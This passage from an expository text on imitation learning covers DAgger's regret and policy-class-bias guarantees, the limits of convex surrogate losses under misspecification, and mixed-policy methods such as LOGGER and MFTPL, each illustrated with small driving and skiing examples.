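where the policy class bias is the last term of the equation, the loss that remains for the best single policy in hindsight. In the kart example, the average own-state loss is 0.33, made up of 0.09 from regret and 0.24 from bias, and the setting from round 3 does better than that, at 0.24.

Nothing in the argument requires the expert to be in Π. If the loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, the bound from the performance difference lemma turns the result into a statement about the task:

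J(π) − J(π*) ≤ μH · (policy class bias + Regret/N).

The same bound holds on average for a policy drawn at random from the sequence, provided that it is drawn once and then drives the whole episode. Drawing at random avoids the search for the best policy, which takes extra data because every candidate has to drive again to be tested on its own states. Practitioners often keep the last policy instead. Bagnell considers this sufficient in most cases, although the theorem does not cover it and Cheng and Boots found a problem in which the policies get steadily worse.

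### What the bias depends on

If the kart's later rounds all look like round 3, its total regret stays at 0.27, so the average regret in the bound falls to 0.01 after 27 rounds. The bound's other term, the bias, stays at 0.24 because no fixed setting can match an expert who uses a steering value of 1 in 40% of the states and 0 in the rest.

The policy class bias also depends on the states visited during training, unlike the misspecification error that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define. If the kart had always ended up in states where the expert steers 1 only a tenth of the time, the same class and expert would have left a bias of 0.09. When the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class, the bias is zero whatever states are visited. Otherwise it is known only after training. In their 2024 paper, Li and Zhang call it "runtime dependent" and hard to control without further assumptions.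 Their 2022 paper takes the worst case over all the mixtures of states that N policies could produce, which gives a value before training, but a very pessimistic one.

On Bagnell's reading of the theorem, either the supervised problem eventually becomes too hard for the policy class, or one of the policies trained along the way imitates the expert well. The first outcome at least shows up during training as a high loss on the aggregated data.

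A high loss of this kind does not prove that the class lacks a good policy. In an example from Li and Zhang's 2024 paper, a learner imitates an expert skier who takes a fast route with a difficult turn just after the start. The class has only two policies, and neither can make the turn. One takes an easy, slightly slower route from the beginning, at a total cost of 1. The other follows the expert onto the fast route, misses the turn, and incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step, or 99 in an episode of 100 steps.

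Li and Zhang score each action by its expert advantage, so a policy's loss on its own states equals its extra cost per step over the expert's.

| Policy that drives | Loss of the easy policy | Loss of the fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fast | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The on-policy objective compares the easy policy's loss of 0.01 in the first row with the fast policy's 0.99 in the second, so the easy policy is clearly better. A round loss compares the two policies within a row, where the fast policy's loss is always lower by 0.01. Both policies would miss the turn, so the turn adds equally to both losses, and never reaching it doesn't lower the easy policy's loss. Any algorithm with low regret therefore chooses the fast policy in nearly every round. The bound still holds, but its bias is close to 0.99, so it guarantees almost nothing.

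Fixing the states makes each round easy to solve, and in the two-step example it avoids a false minimum. But it can cause training to settle on a policy far from the best one in the class, as in the ski example, and the regret does not show this.

### How many rounds it takes

Ross and colleagues proved that, with a strongly convex loss and unlimited data in each round, order H rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring some policy's loss on the states it visits to within order 1/H of the bias. The regret then adds only a constant number of mismatches over an episode. For a general task cost, the number of rounds is of order μH.

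With finite data, the losses in each round are only estimates. If there are m episodes in each of N rounds and losses lie between 0 and 1, the estimation error adds at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) with probability 1 − δ. Reducing this term to 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 episodes across all rounds.

Experiments have needed far fewer. The off-road car of Pan and colleagues learned to imitate its planner in three rounds, a case that Yan and colleagues cite as evidence that the standard analysis is too cautious. That analysis allows for losses that an adversary might choose, whereas in imitation learning the expert stays the same from round to round. For losses that are convex, smooth and never negative, they proved that the gap between the average loss and the bias ξ shrinks roughly as

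1/N + √(ξ/N).

Ignoring constants, this is 0.01 after 100 rounds if ξ is 0, but about 0.06 if ξ is 0.24, as it was for the kart. By this bound, when the class cannot represent the expert, the loss has a higher floor and approaches it more slowly. The realizable case has an even better guarantee if each round's minimisation is exact and the loss has a unique minimiser. Under those conditions, according to *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* (2022), the total regret of *follow-the-leader* never exceeds a fixed constant, regardless of the number of rounds.

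### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. All the learners were linear, so the training losses were convex, as the theory requires.

In Super Tux Kart, the linear steering rule drove on a track floating in space and was scored by its falls per lap. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. More demonstrations did not help cloning because the expert's laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. SMILe's policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy hardly ever fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

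The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of every move. The learner used four linear classifiers, one for each button (left, right, jump and speed). Their inputs were 27,152 binary features describing the surroundings in the last four images, Mario's recent actions and his condition. The score was the distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage, which was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

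Cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing next to a wall. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but they received labels for that situation and learned to jump out of it. They reached an average of 2,980 units when the expert controlled Mario only in the first round, and 3,030 when β_n halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the first schedule did slightly worse because it collected a lot of nearly identical data from a stuck Mario. When β_n shrank by only a tenth per round, learning was much slower and scores were still rising after 20 rounds.

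Even the best version covered only about 70% of a stage. Linear classifiers would likely fall short when imitating a program that can look ahead, but the experiment did not include a richer policy class, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall came from misspecification.

The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words one letter at a time, using the image of the current letter and the learner's own guess at the previous one. A linear classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of the characters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the learner's own guesses, reached 85.5%. SEARN did about as well as DAgger when it replaced most or all of the old policy in each round, a setting that had proved unstable in Super Mario. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the learner having little influence on its own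 inputs in this task, because only 26 of them encode the previous guess and the other 128 are pixels.

### Neural networks

The regret guarantees do not extend to neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights. Bagnell reports that the approach still works remarkably well with many learners the theory does not cover, and recent work applies it to language models.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in software projects, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the expert. In each of an episode's many turns, the agent searches files, edits code or runs a command. A random draw decides whether the student or the expert acts at each turn, and the expert's share declines during training. The expert labels every turn, whoever acts. Mixing the two matters more here than in a racing game,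 because a weak student acting alone fails so early that the expert would mostly label hopeless situations.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the two students trained with DAgger solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks. The strongest rival method, on-policy distillation, scored 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points lower. In distillation, the student always acts and learns to match the expert's probabilities for the words the student produced. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, DAgger led by one task for the smaller student and three for the larger. Both methods train on states that the student reaches, so that alone cannot explain the difference. It could come from having the expert take some of the turns or from the kind of label, since DAgger's students learn from the expert's own actions. A variant that used the same kind of label, but had the student act first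 and the expert finish the episode, did only about as well as distillation, which suggests that the way the two take turns matters.

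## What a convex surrogate loss does and does not guarantee

The logarithmic regret bound for follow-the-leader assumes that the loss in each round is strongly convex. Knowing the loss function is not enough to tell whether a learner meets this assumption, because the literature uses "convex" for three different properties. Even when the assumption holds, low regret in the squared or hinge loss does not guarantee a low mismatch rate if the expert is outside the policy class.

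### Three meanings of "convex"

Nearly all common surrogate losses are convex in the predicted action. For example, the squared loss (b − expert's action)² is a parabola in the predicted action b, no matter what kind of model produced b.

A loss can also be convex in the policy's parameters, which depends on both the loss and the model. The regret bounds rely on this convexity because training adjusts the parameters. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out the main case where convexity in the model's output guarantees convexity in the parameters, which is when the output is linear in the parameters.

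Finally, a policy class is closed under averaging if averaging the outputs of any two of its policies in every state always gives a policy in the class. This property does not depend on the loss.

The linear steering rule wᵀx + b with squared loss has all three properties. If one rule gives a pixel a weight of 2 and another gives it 4, their average is a linear rule that gives it 3.

A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx + b and presses a button if the score is positive. The hinge loss is convex in the score and in the weights, and the average of two linear scores is also a linear score. But the average of two classifiers' decisions can't always be reproduced by a linear classifier. If one classifier presses when x > 0 and another when x > 1, averaging their decisions gives a policy that presses half the time when x is between 0 and 1, which no linear classifier does.

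A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the speed is above 3, with a fixed output for each path through the questions. Moving a threshold leaves the training loss unchanged until the threshold passes a data point, and then the loss jumps, so the loss is not convex in the thresholds. Trees of a fixed size are also not closed under averaging. For example, the average of a tree that splits only at 1 and a tree that splits only at 2 has three output levels, so representing it takes two questions instead of one.

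A surrogate loss that is convex in a neural network's output can be non-convex in its weights, even with one hidden unit. Suppose the output is v · tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of both v and w leaves every output the same. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 0, so every output is 0. If the original network fits the expert better than a constant 0 does, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end. Averaging the outputs of two such networks also generally gives a function that one hidden unit cannot represent.

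| Policy class and loss | Convex in the action | Convex in the parameters | Closed under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regressor, squared loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear classifier, hinge loss | Yes, in the score | Yes | Scores yes, decisions no |
| Decision tree of fixed size, squared loss | Yes | No | No |
| Neural network of fixed size, squared loss | Yes | No | No |

According to *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012), linear predictors with convex losses are essentially the only case that leads to a convex optimisation problem. Here "linear" includes models linear in hand-picked features of the input. Closure under averaging matters mostly for mixed policies, which supply the averages that the class lacks by drawing a member of the class at every step.

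### What convexity in the parameters buys

In *Mind the Duality Gap*, Kakade and Shalev-Shwartz derive logarithmic regret bounds for both follow-the-leader and a form of gradient descent when the losses are strongly convex.

Online gradient descent still works if the losses are convex but not strongly convex. After each round, it takes a small step against the gradient of that round's loss, so w_{n+1} = w_n − ηg_n, where g_n is the gradient and η the step size. Hazan, Kalai and colleagues, in *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization*, trace the method's analysis to Zinkevich (2003), who showed that its regret over N rounds is of order √N.

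The proof is short. Let w* be the best fixed parameters in hindsight. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

F_n(w_n) − F_n(w*) ≤ g_n · (w_n − w*).

The gradient step changes the squared distance to w* as follows:

‖w_{n+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_n − w*‖² − 2η g_n · (w_n − w*) + η²‖g_n‖².

A round in which the learner does much worse than w* therefore also brings it closer to w*, apart from the small last term. Over N rounds the squared distances cancel in pairs. If D is the starting distance from w* and G is the steepest slope, this leaves

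Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²N/2,

which equals DG√N when η = D/(G√N). If D and G are both 1, the average regret is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. By comparison, the kart's logarithmic bound falls from 0.056 to 0.001 over the same rounds.

Follow-the-leader can fail badly without strong convexity. Suppose w lies between −1 and 1, and the losses in successive rounds are w/2, −w, w, −w and so on. After round 1 the leader is w = −1, which has a loss of 1 in round 2. The leader is then w = 1, which has a loss of 1 in round 3. Follow-the-leader keeps switching this way and has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while w = 0 always has zero loss. *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* gives an imitation learning example in which a linear policy moves through a grid and the expert's noisy advice changes from one round to the next. Follow-the-leader again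 swings back and forth, and it accumulates much more regret than online gradient descent.

The usual remedy is to add a regularisation penalty to the objective. Ross and colleagues penalised large weights by adding (λ/2)wᵀw to the loss, with λ = 0.0001 for the Super Mario classifiers. This makes even the hinge loss strongly convex in the penalised weights, though only slightly. If the data add no further curvature and the slope is at most 1, the bound on average regret after their 20 rounds is about 1,000. The experiment therefore satisfied the theory's condition, but the bound is too loose to explain why DAgger did well.

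A different penalty grows as the learner's parameters move away from their earlier values. For smooth convex losses, follow-the-leader with this penalty has regret of at most order √N when the expert is outside the policy class, and constant regret when the expert is inside. More precisely, the bound depends on how much worse the best overall policy does in each round than the best policy for that round alone. For the kart with a fixed wheel, this gap was 0.01 in the first two rounds and 0 in the third, even though the policy class bias was 0.24. So regret can stay small in a badly misspecified problem, provided the same imperfect policy is close to best in most rounds.

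### Convexity in the outputs alone

The constant regret bound for follow-the-leader in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* requires the loss to be strongly convex in the policy's outputs, such as the mean steering angle. The squared loss meets this requirement for any network, because the loss doesn't have to be convex in the network's parameters.

The proof requires the expert to be in the policy class. Suppose the first policy gives every expert action nonzero probability. With unlimited data, round 1 then covers every state the expert can reach, and minimising the loss exactly gives a policy that matches the expert in all of them. That policy never leaves those states, so all the regret comes from round 1.

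If the policy class doesn't contain the expert, the minimiser has to accept higher loss on some states to reduce it on others, and this balance may change with every new batch. The guarantee then requires the loss to be convex in the policy's parameters, so the weaker condition is not enough when the class is misspecified.

Even low regret may not mean good behaviour. The same paper reports experiments in which linear policies learned to imitate neural network experts that controlled simulated one-legged and two-legged robots. AdaGrad, a variant of online gradient descent, matched the average squared loss of the other methods but earned much less reward.

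### Calibrated losses and unrestricted classes

Classification theory makes it possible to ask when a low surrogate loss implies a low mismatch rate. Let the expert choose between +1 and −1, and let the learner act on the sign of a score f. Suppose the expert picks +1 on 70% of visits to some state. The exponential loss e^(−yf), where y is the expert's action, then averages

0.7e^(−f) + 0.3e^f.

The expected loss is lowest at f ≈ 0.42, where it is 0.917. Every score with the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least 1. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever one action is more common than the other, scores with the wrong sign have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a score of 0. The squared, hinge, logarithmic and exponential losses all meet this condition.

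For any such loss, they prove that

ψ(excess mismatch rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

where ψ is an increasing function that depends on the loss, and "excess" means above the best value that any function could achieve. With an unrestricted class, driving the surrogate to its minimum therefore also minimises the mismatch rate. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so a surrogate loss within 0.005 of its minimum keeps the mismatch rate within 0.1 of its own. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, and 0.005 guarantees 0.005.

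The proof treats each state separately, and an unrestricted class lets the learner fit each state separately too. In a restricted class, a change that improves the score in one state may worsen it in another. The inequality still holds, but its right-hand side can't fall below the gap between the lowest surrogate loss the class can achieve and the lowest an unrestricted learner can achieve.

### A surrogate that picks the wrong linear rule

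Ben-David and colleagues use four points on a line to show how much can go wrong with a convex surrogate loss. In a driving version of their example, the learner sees only x, the car's distance in metres to the left of the lane's centre, and must steer right (+1) or left (−1).

- In 40% of states the car is 0.1 m left of centre, and the expert steers right.
- In 40% it is 0.1 m right of centre, and the expert steers left.
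- In 10% it is 1 m to the left, turning into a parking bay, and the expert steers further left.
- In 10% it is 1 m to the right, turning into a bay on that side, and the expert steers further right.

The learner's score is wx plus a constant, which is 0 at the optimum because the data are symmetric. If w is positive, the learner steers towards the centre and disagrees with the expert only in the bays. Its mismatch rate is then 0.2, the lowest any linear rule can achieve, compared with 0.8 if w is negative and the learner steers away from the centre.

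| Weight w | Mismatch rate | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| −1 (lowest hinge loss) | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Minimizing the hinge loss gives the reversed rule, and so does minimizing any other calibrated convex loss. For such a loss φ, the average is 0.8φ(0.1w) + 0.2φ(−w). Its slope at w = 0 is (0.08 − 0.2)φ′(0), which is positive because φ′(0) is negative. Since the average is convex and rising at 0, its minimum is at a negative w.

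The states near the centre are four times as common, but their scores are only a tenth as large, so they have less influence on w. The 0-1 loss ignores the size of a score, whereas a convex loss keeps growing as a wrong score gets larger. Ben-David and colleagues move the states near the centre even closer to it, which makes the rule that minimizes the surrogate loss wrong almost all the time, even when some linear rule has an arbitrarily small mismatch rate.

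The expert here is consistent, so a policy class that could bend its rule at 0.5 m would match the expert everywhere. More data would not change the linear learner's choice. Minimising the mismatch rate directly would change it, but that problem is NP-hard for linear rules with many inputs, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

The hinge loss still gives a guarantee if a good rule also has a clear margin. Suppose some linear rule with weights of length at most B scores at least 1 in the expert's direction in all but a share ν of the states. Minimizing the hinge loss then gives a mismatch rate of at most (B + 1)ν. In the parking example, B is 10 and ν is 0.2, so the bound is 2.2, which is useless because a rate can't exceed 1. If the bays made up 1% of states instead, the bound would be 0.11.

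No convex loss can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of two, and many give a worse one. The guarantee deteriorates with B² for the squared loss and exponentially for the exponential loss. Ben-David and colleagues prove that it deteriorates at least quadratically for every loss that is strongly convex in the score. Strong convexity in the weights makes follow-the-leader's regret small, but a designer who gets it from a strongly curved loss gives up some protection against a high mismatch rate. Adding a penalty on the weights to the hinge loss avoids that trade-off, but the regret bound is then the weak one above.

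### Guarantees for a restricted class

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, considers the classical theory irrelevant when the class is restricted, and develops what are known as H-consistency bounds. The H stands for "hypothesis set", another name for the class, and has nothing to do with the horizon. These bounds compare the learner with the best member of its class. For the hinge loss and a class that can produce any score at any single input, the bound is

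(mismatch rate − best in class) + M₀₁ ≤ (hinge loss − best in class) + M_hinge.

Each M is a minimizability gap, the difference between the best average loss in the class and the average loss if the learner could choose a different member of the class for each state. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) notes that the gap is zero whenever the class does as well as an unrestricted one. Under misspecification it can dominate the bound. In the parking example, a separate choice for each state would bring both losses to 0, so M₀₁ is 0.2 and M_hinge is 0.88. For the rule that minimises the hinge loss, the bound becomes

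(0.8 − 0.2) + 0.2 ≤ (0.88 − 0.88) + 0.88,

or 0.8 ≤ 0.88. This is true, but it would permit an even worse rule.

More recent work has improved the other part of these bounds. For smooth losses such as the logarithmic loss, the bound on the mismatch rate typically scales with the square root of the surrogate's excess, while for the hinge loss it scales linearly. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) constructs losses that are linear for scores between −1 and 1 and curve smoothly outside that range. These have the hinge loss's linear guarantee and are as easy to optimise as smooth losses. One of them beat the logarithmic loss by 2.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with some labels deliberately corrupted. But the minimizability gaps remain in the bound, and because the new losses are convex with a negative slope at 0, minimising them also gives the reversed rule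 in the parking example.

If the expert is inconsistent, minimising a convex surrogate can fail even when the class contains a rule that no other function can beat. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove that for any linear rule and any convex loss of this kind, there are data for which the rule is the best of all possible rules but the surrogate's minimiser is almost perpendicular to it. Their remedy is to collect several labels for each input and train on the majority answer. As the number of labels grows, the learned rule approaches the best one, provided that the class contains it. An imitation learner could do this by querying an inconsistent expert repeatedly in the same state. This would not help in the parking example, where the expert always gives the same answer in a given state.

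Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, obtain a positive result for the hinge loss and similar piecewise linear losses. They also assume that the class contains the best decision rule, but they pass the linear score through an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, so the loss from a large wrong score is at most 2.

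Levelling off the loss helps even in the parking example, which their theorem does not cover. The correct rule's loss approaches 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 as w grows, and the reversed rule's loss approaches 1.6 as w becomes very negative, so the correct rule now has the lowest loss. However, the loss is no longer convex in w. It has a local minimum of about 0.93 near w = −2, and an algorithm that starts at w = 0 and moves downhill ends up there. Levelling off the loss therefore puts the lowest point in the right place but removes the guarantee of finding it.

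### The drifting car with fixed states

A surrogate's disagreement with the mismatch rate isn't always harmful. In the drifting-car problem, the learner steers back with the same probability p everywhere, while the expert steers back only at the edge. Fix the share of edge states at q, as one round of training does. The mismatch rate is

(1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its minimum is at p = 0 if q is below one half and at p = 1 if q is above. Now write the expert's action as 1 for steering back and 0 for holding, and use the squared distance between p and that action:

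(1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)².

The slope of the expected squared loss is 2(p − q), so its minimum is at p = q. The logarithmic loss has its minimum there too. Minimising either loss therefore recovers the probability of each action, whereas minimising the hinge loss recovers only the more common action. Finocchiaro and colleagues make this distinction in general terms.

On the expert's states q is 1/11, so the squared loss gives p = 0.091. The mismatch rate on those states is then 0.165, compared with 0.091 for p = 0, so the surrogate has made the policy worse on the measure it was meant to stand in for. But when the two policies drive, the car with p = 0.091 disagrees with the expert 52% of the time in the long run, while the car with p = 0 disagrees all the time, because minimising the mismatch rate removed the tendency to steer back that the squared loss partly kept.

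The squared loss also responds more smoothly to changes in the data. If q rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the minimizer of the squared loss moves by 0.02, but the minimizer of the mismatch rate jumps from 0 to 1. Follow-the-leader depends on small changes in the data causing only small changes in the leader.

### Averaging incompatible actions

The same averaging is dangerous when the expert has two good options and everything between them is bad. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead. The expert steers left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time, and the learner must output a single steering angle b. The average squared loss is

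0.5(b + 1)² + 0.5(b − 1)² = b² + 1.

If the expert goes left and right equally often, the average squared loss is lowest at b = 0, which takes the car into the obstacle. A learner that always passed on the left would be safe, but its average squared loss would be 2, twice the loss at b = 0. If the expert goes right 60% of the time, the minimum is at b = 0.2, which probably still hits the obstacle.

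This happens because the loss is convex in the action. A convex loss at the midpoint of two actions is no higher than the average of its values at those actions. So when the demonstrations are split evenly between left and right, any convex loss that treats the two sides alike has an average in the middle no higher than on either side. The task's true loss is 1 in the middle and 0 on either side.

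The absolute loss |b − expert's action| is also convex, but it does better when the split is uneven. If the expert goes right 60% of the time, the loss is lowest at b = 1, the side the expert chooses more often. If the expert goes right 50% of the time, every angle between left and right has the same loss.

A deterministic expert causes the same conflict if the learner can't represent or observe what determines which side the expert chooses. On-policy training helps if the learner can see its position and the expert always continues to the nearer side once the car is slightly off-centre. Directly in front of the obstacle, however, more queries only produce more conflicting answers.

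Changing the loss may not be enough either. The robot policies in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* draw each action from a bell curve of fixed width. For these policies, minimising the logarithmic loss is the same as minimising the squared loss of the curve's centre, so the most likely action is again straight ahead. The class needs to allow two separate peaks, for instance by assigning a separate probability to each of a list of steering angles. Minimising the logarithmic loss then gives left and right a probability of one half each and straight ahead a probability of zero. Even this policy can crash if it draws a new action independently at every step and its input doesn't show which way it has started to turn. If clearing the obstacle takes three steps in the same direction, it succeeds a quarter of the time.

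## Mixing policies when the class is not convex

Minimising a convex surrogate can produce a policy with a much higher mismatch rate than the best one in its class. A learner could instead use the mismatch rate itself, which suits any policy class, including decision trees. Li and Zhang (2022) proved that low regret is then impossible in general if the learner runs a single member of the class in each round, but possible if it may switch between members at random during an episode.

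### Two policies that are wrong wherever they go

Suppose the drifting car has only two policies, always hold (p = 0) and always steer back (p = 1). The expert still holds at the centre and steers back at the edge, so exactly one policy agrees with the expert in each state.

Always hold spends its time at the edge and always steer back mostly at the centre, so their mismatch rates on their own states are 1 and 0.909. Each policy would do well on the states that the other one visits. DAgger's follow-the-leader rule therefore keeps switching between them, as it does here after starting with always hold:

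| Round | Policy that drives | Loss of always hold | Loss of always steer back | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Steer back | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 3 | Steer back | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 4 | Hold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Steer back | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Total | | 2.273 | 2.727 | 4.727 |

The regret after five rounds is about 2.45, and it would keep growing however the learner chose between the two policies. Whichever policy drives, the learner's loss is at least 0.909 per round. The two policies' losses add up to 1 in every round, so the better policy's total over N rounds is at most N/2. The regret is therefore at least 0.409 per round. The lowest achievable regret is 0.45 per round, which occurs when always hold drives in 45% of the rounds, and follow-the-leader settles into this proportion.

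Li and Zhang prove their theorem with a three-state problem. From the start state, action L leads to a left state and action R to a right state, and the agent stays in that state until the episode ends. The expert plays L at the start, R in the left state and L in the right state. The class contains only "always L" and "always R", so each policy chooses a different action from the expert at every step after the first. With H steps per episode, the regret over N rounds is at least N(H − 2)/(2H), or 0.49 per round when H is 100. The bound holds for any learner that runs one policy from the class per round, including one that picks the policy at random.

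The problem is otherwise easy, since the expert and the environment are deterministic and the recoverability constant μ is 1. Scoring actions by their expert advantage instead of by mismatches doesn't help either. If the penalty is 1 for playing L in the left state or R in the right state and 0 otherwise, the regret is at least N(H − 1)/(2H). The drifting car example would not prove this second result, because steering back at the centre has an advantage of zero, so a policy that always steers back is perfect by that measure.

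### Why choosing at random does not help

*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) attributes a similar argument about forecasting to Cover. In each of N rounds, a forecaster predicts 0 or 1, and an opponent then announces the correct answer. If the opponent always announces the opposite of the prediction, the forecaster is wrong in every round. One of the two constant forecasts is right in at least half the rounds, so the regret is at least N/2.

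A forecaster can keep its regret low by randomising if the opponent must fix the answer before the forecaster tosses the coin, even if the opponent knows the probabilities and every earlier toss. Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) write in *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning* that randomised algorithms can "surprise the adversary often enough". Under this rule, Shalev-Shwartz shows that the expected regret against the two constant forecasts need not exceed √(0.5 · N · ln 2), which is about 59 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

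An imitation learner that draws one policy at random and then runs it gains nothing from the draw being unpredictable, because the states it encounters depend on the policy it drew. Although the environment follows fixed rules, the effect is the same as if an opponent had seen the result of the draw before responding.

Cover's result also fails if some member of the class is always right. A forecaster can then discard each member at its first mistake, and with B members it discards at most B − 1. The same elimination works for imitation when the class contains a deterministic expert's policy, because the learner can rule out any policy it sees disagree with the expert. The impossibility therefore arises only when the class is misspecified.

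### Drawing a policy at every step

Li and Zhang avoid the impossibility result by letting the learner run mixed policies. For a class of policies h_1 to h_B and nonnegative weights u_1 to u_B that sum to 1, the mixed policy π_u draws h_i with probability u_i at every step and takes its action. SEARN and SMILe also mix at every decision, but Li and Zhang do so to supply the convexity that the class lacks.

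The average of two valid sets of weights is another valid set, so the possible weights form a convex set. On the fixed states of round n, the loss of the mixture is simply the weighted average of its members' losses:

F_n(π_u) = u_1 F_n(h_1) + … + u_B F_n(h_B).

A mixture's expected loss is linear in the weights, and therefore convex, even if the members are decision trees. A linear function on the set of possible weights has a minimum at a corner, where a single member has all the weight. The best mixture in hindsight is no better than the best single member, so allowing mixtures does not raise the standard that defines regret.

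In the drifting car example, p is the weight on the policy that always steers back. At p = 0.1, the car spends half its time at the edge. Both policies in the mixture then have a loss of 0.5, as does the mixture itself, so there is no regret. Online gradient descent finds this value of p. The gradient step raises p when it is below 0.1, because the car is then at the edge more than half the time, and lowers p when it is above 0.1. Starting from 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, p falls to 0.11 after ten rounds.

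The mixture's loss on its own states is therefore far below that of either member, even though its loss in any one round lies between theirs. This is possible because the members' losses of 1 and 0.909 are each measured on the states that member visits, and the mixture visits states in different proportions from either. A mixture with p = 0.246 does better, with a loss of 0.393 on its own states, but low regret does not require the best mixture.

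### One draw per step or one per episode

A learner could also draw one member at the start of an episode and use it for the whole episode. This doesn't work in the car example. With equal weights, the car either always holds or always steers back in a given episode, and the average mismatch rate is 0.955.

This figure assumes that one member is drawn at the start of each episode and used throughout. Pooling the states from both kinds of episode and scoring a fresh draw in each state would wrongly give a rate of 0.5, because exactly one of the two members is right in each state. The calculation has to account for the fact that the car's position is strong evidence of which member was drawn. In a long episode, a car at the centre is almost certainly being driven by the member that always steers back, which is wrong there. For a car at the edge, the probability is about 92% that the driver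 is the member that always holds, which is wrong there too.

Li and Zhang found this problem in a 2017 theorem by Wen Sun and colleagues, who had proposed mixing by the episode. Low regret in the pooled loss does not guarantee low cost. In the three-state problem with 100 steps, the pooled calculation gives an extra cost of 49.5, but the true extra cost is 99.

The random draw in the DAgger guarantee of Ross and colleagues avoids this problem because the guarantee evaluates each round's policy on the states that policy visits. A learner can combine the two kinds of draw by selecting a training round once, then drawing a policy from that round's mixture at every step.

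### LOGGER

Li and Zhang turn this idea into a general procedure called LOGGER (Linear Loss Aggregation). Each round has four stages:

1. An online learning algorithm for linear losses chooses the weights.
2. The mixed policy with these weights runs in the environment, and the expert labels a sample of the states it visits.
3. The learner computes the average loss of every member on those states.
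4. The online algorithm receives this list of losses and updates the weights.

A standard choice for the online algorithm is Hedge, which multiplies each policy's weight by a factor that shrinks as that policy's loss grows. For a class of B policies, its regret over N rounds is of order √(N ln B), so the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret grows only in proportion to ln B. For example, suppose each policy presses a button whenever at least one feature from a chosen set is present. With 30 features there are 2³⁰ such policies, or about a billion, but ln B is only about 21.

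The computation is much harder, because Hedge has to store and update a billion weights. Ordinary supervised training avoids this by searching for the best member directly. The 2022 paper therefore assumes an "oracle", a training routine that returns the member with the lowest loss on any given dataset. This is a strong assumption, since minimising the mismatch rate is NP-hard even for linear rules. Li and Zhang defend it by arguing that without such a routine, a learner may not even be able to solve supervised learning, a special case of imitation.

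One call to this routine yields a single member of the class, which is what the impossibility theorem rules out. Li and Zhang's method, MFTPL (Mixed Follow the Perturbed Leader), instead calls the routine many times in each round. Each call uses all the data collected so far plus some made-up examples with random costs. The made-up examples differ between calls, so the results differ too, and the learner mixes the resulting policies with equal weights.

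In the car problem, suppose the random examples add normally distributed noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, to the difference between the two members' total losses. If "always hold" leads by 12.8, the noise reverses the lead in 10% of training runs. The mixture then has p = 0.1, so both members have the same loss in the next round and the lead doesn't change. Without the noise, a lead of any size would put all the weight on "always hold".

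Averaging over the noise has the same effect as a regularisation penalty on the weights, so small changes in the data cause small changes in the mixture. With enough training runs, the data almost completely determine the mixture. An opponent who waited to see the mixture would therefore learn hardly anything new, so Cover's argument no longer applies.

The number of training runs needed for a good approximation depends only on the number of actions and the logarithm of the number of states, not on the size of the class. The bound can still be large. For two actions and a trillion states, it is about 12,500 runs per round to bring each action's probability within 0.05 of its ideal value in every state, with 95% confidence.

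### What the noise requires

The made-up examples must be able to change the ranking of any two policies. The 2022 method assumes a small separator set, which is a short list of states where any two different policies in the class differ on at least one state. The billion button rules have a separator set of 30 states, each with a single feature present, because two different rules must differ in some feature. Small separator sets are known for only a few classes, including linear ones.

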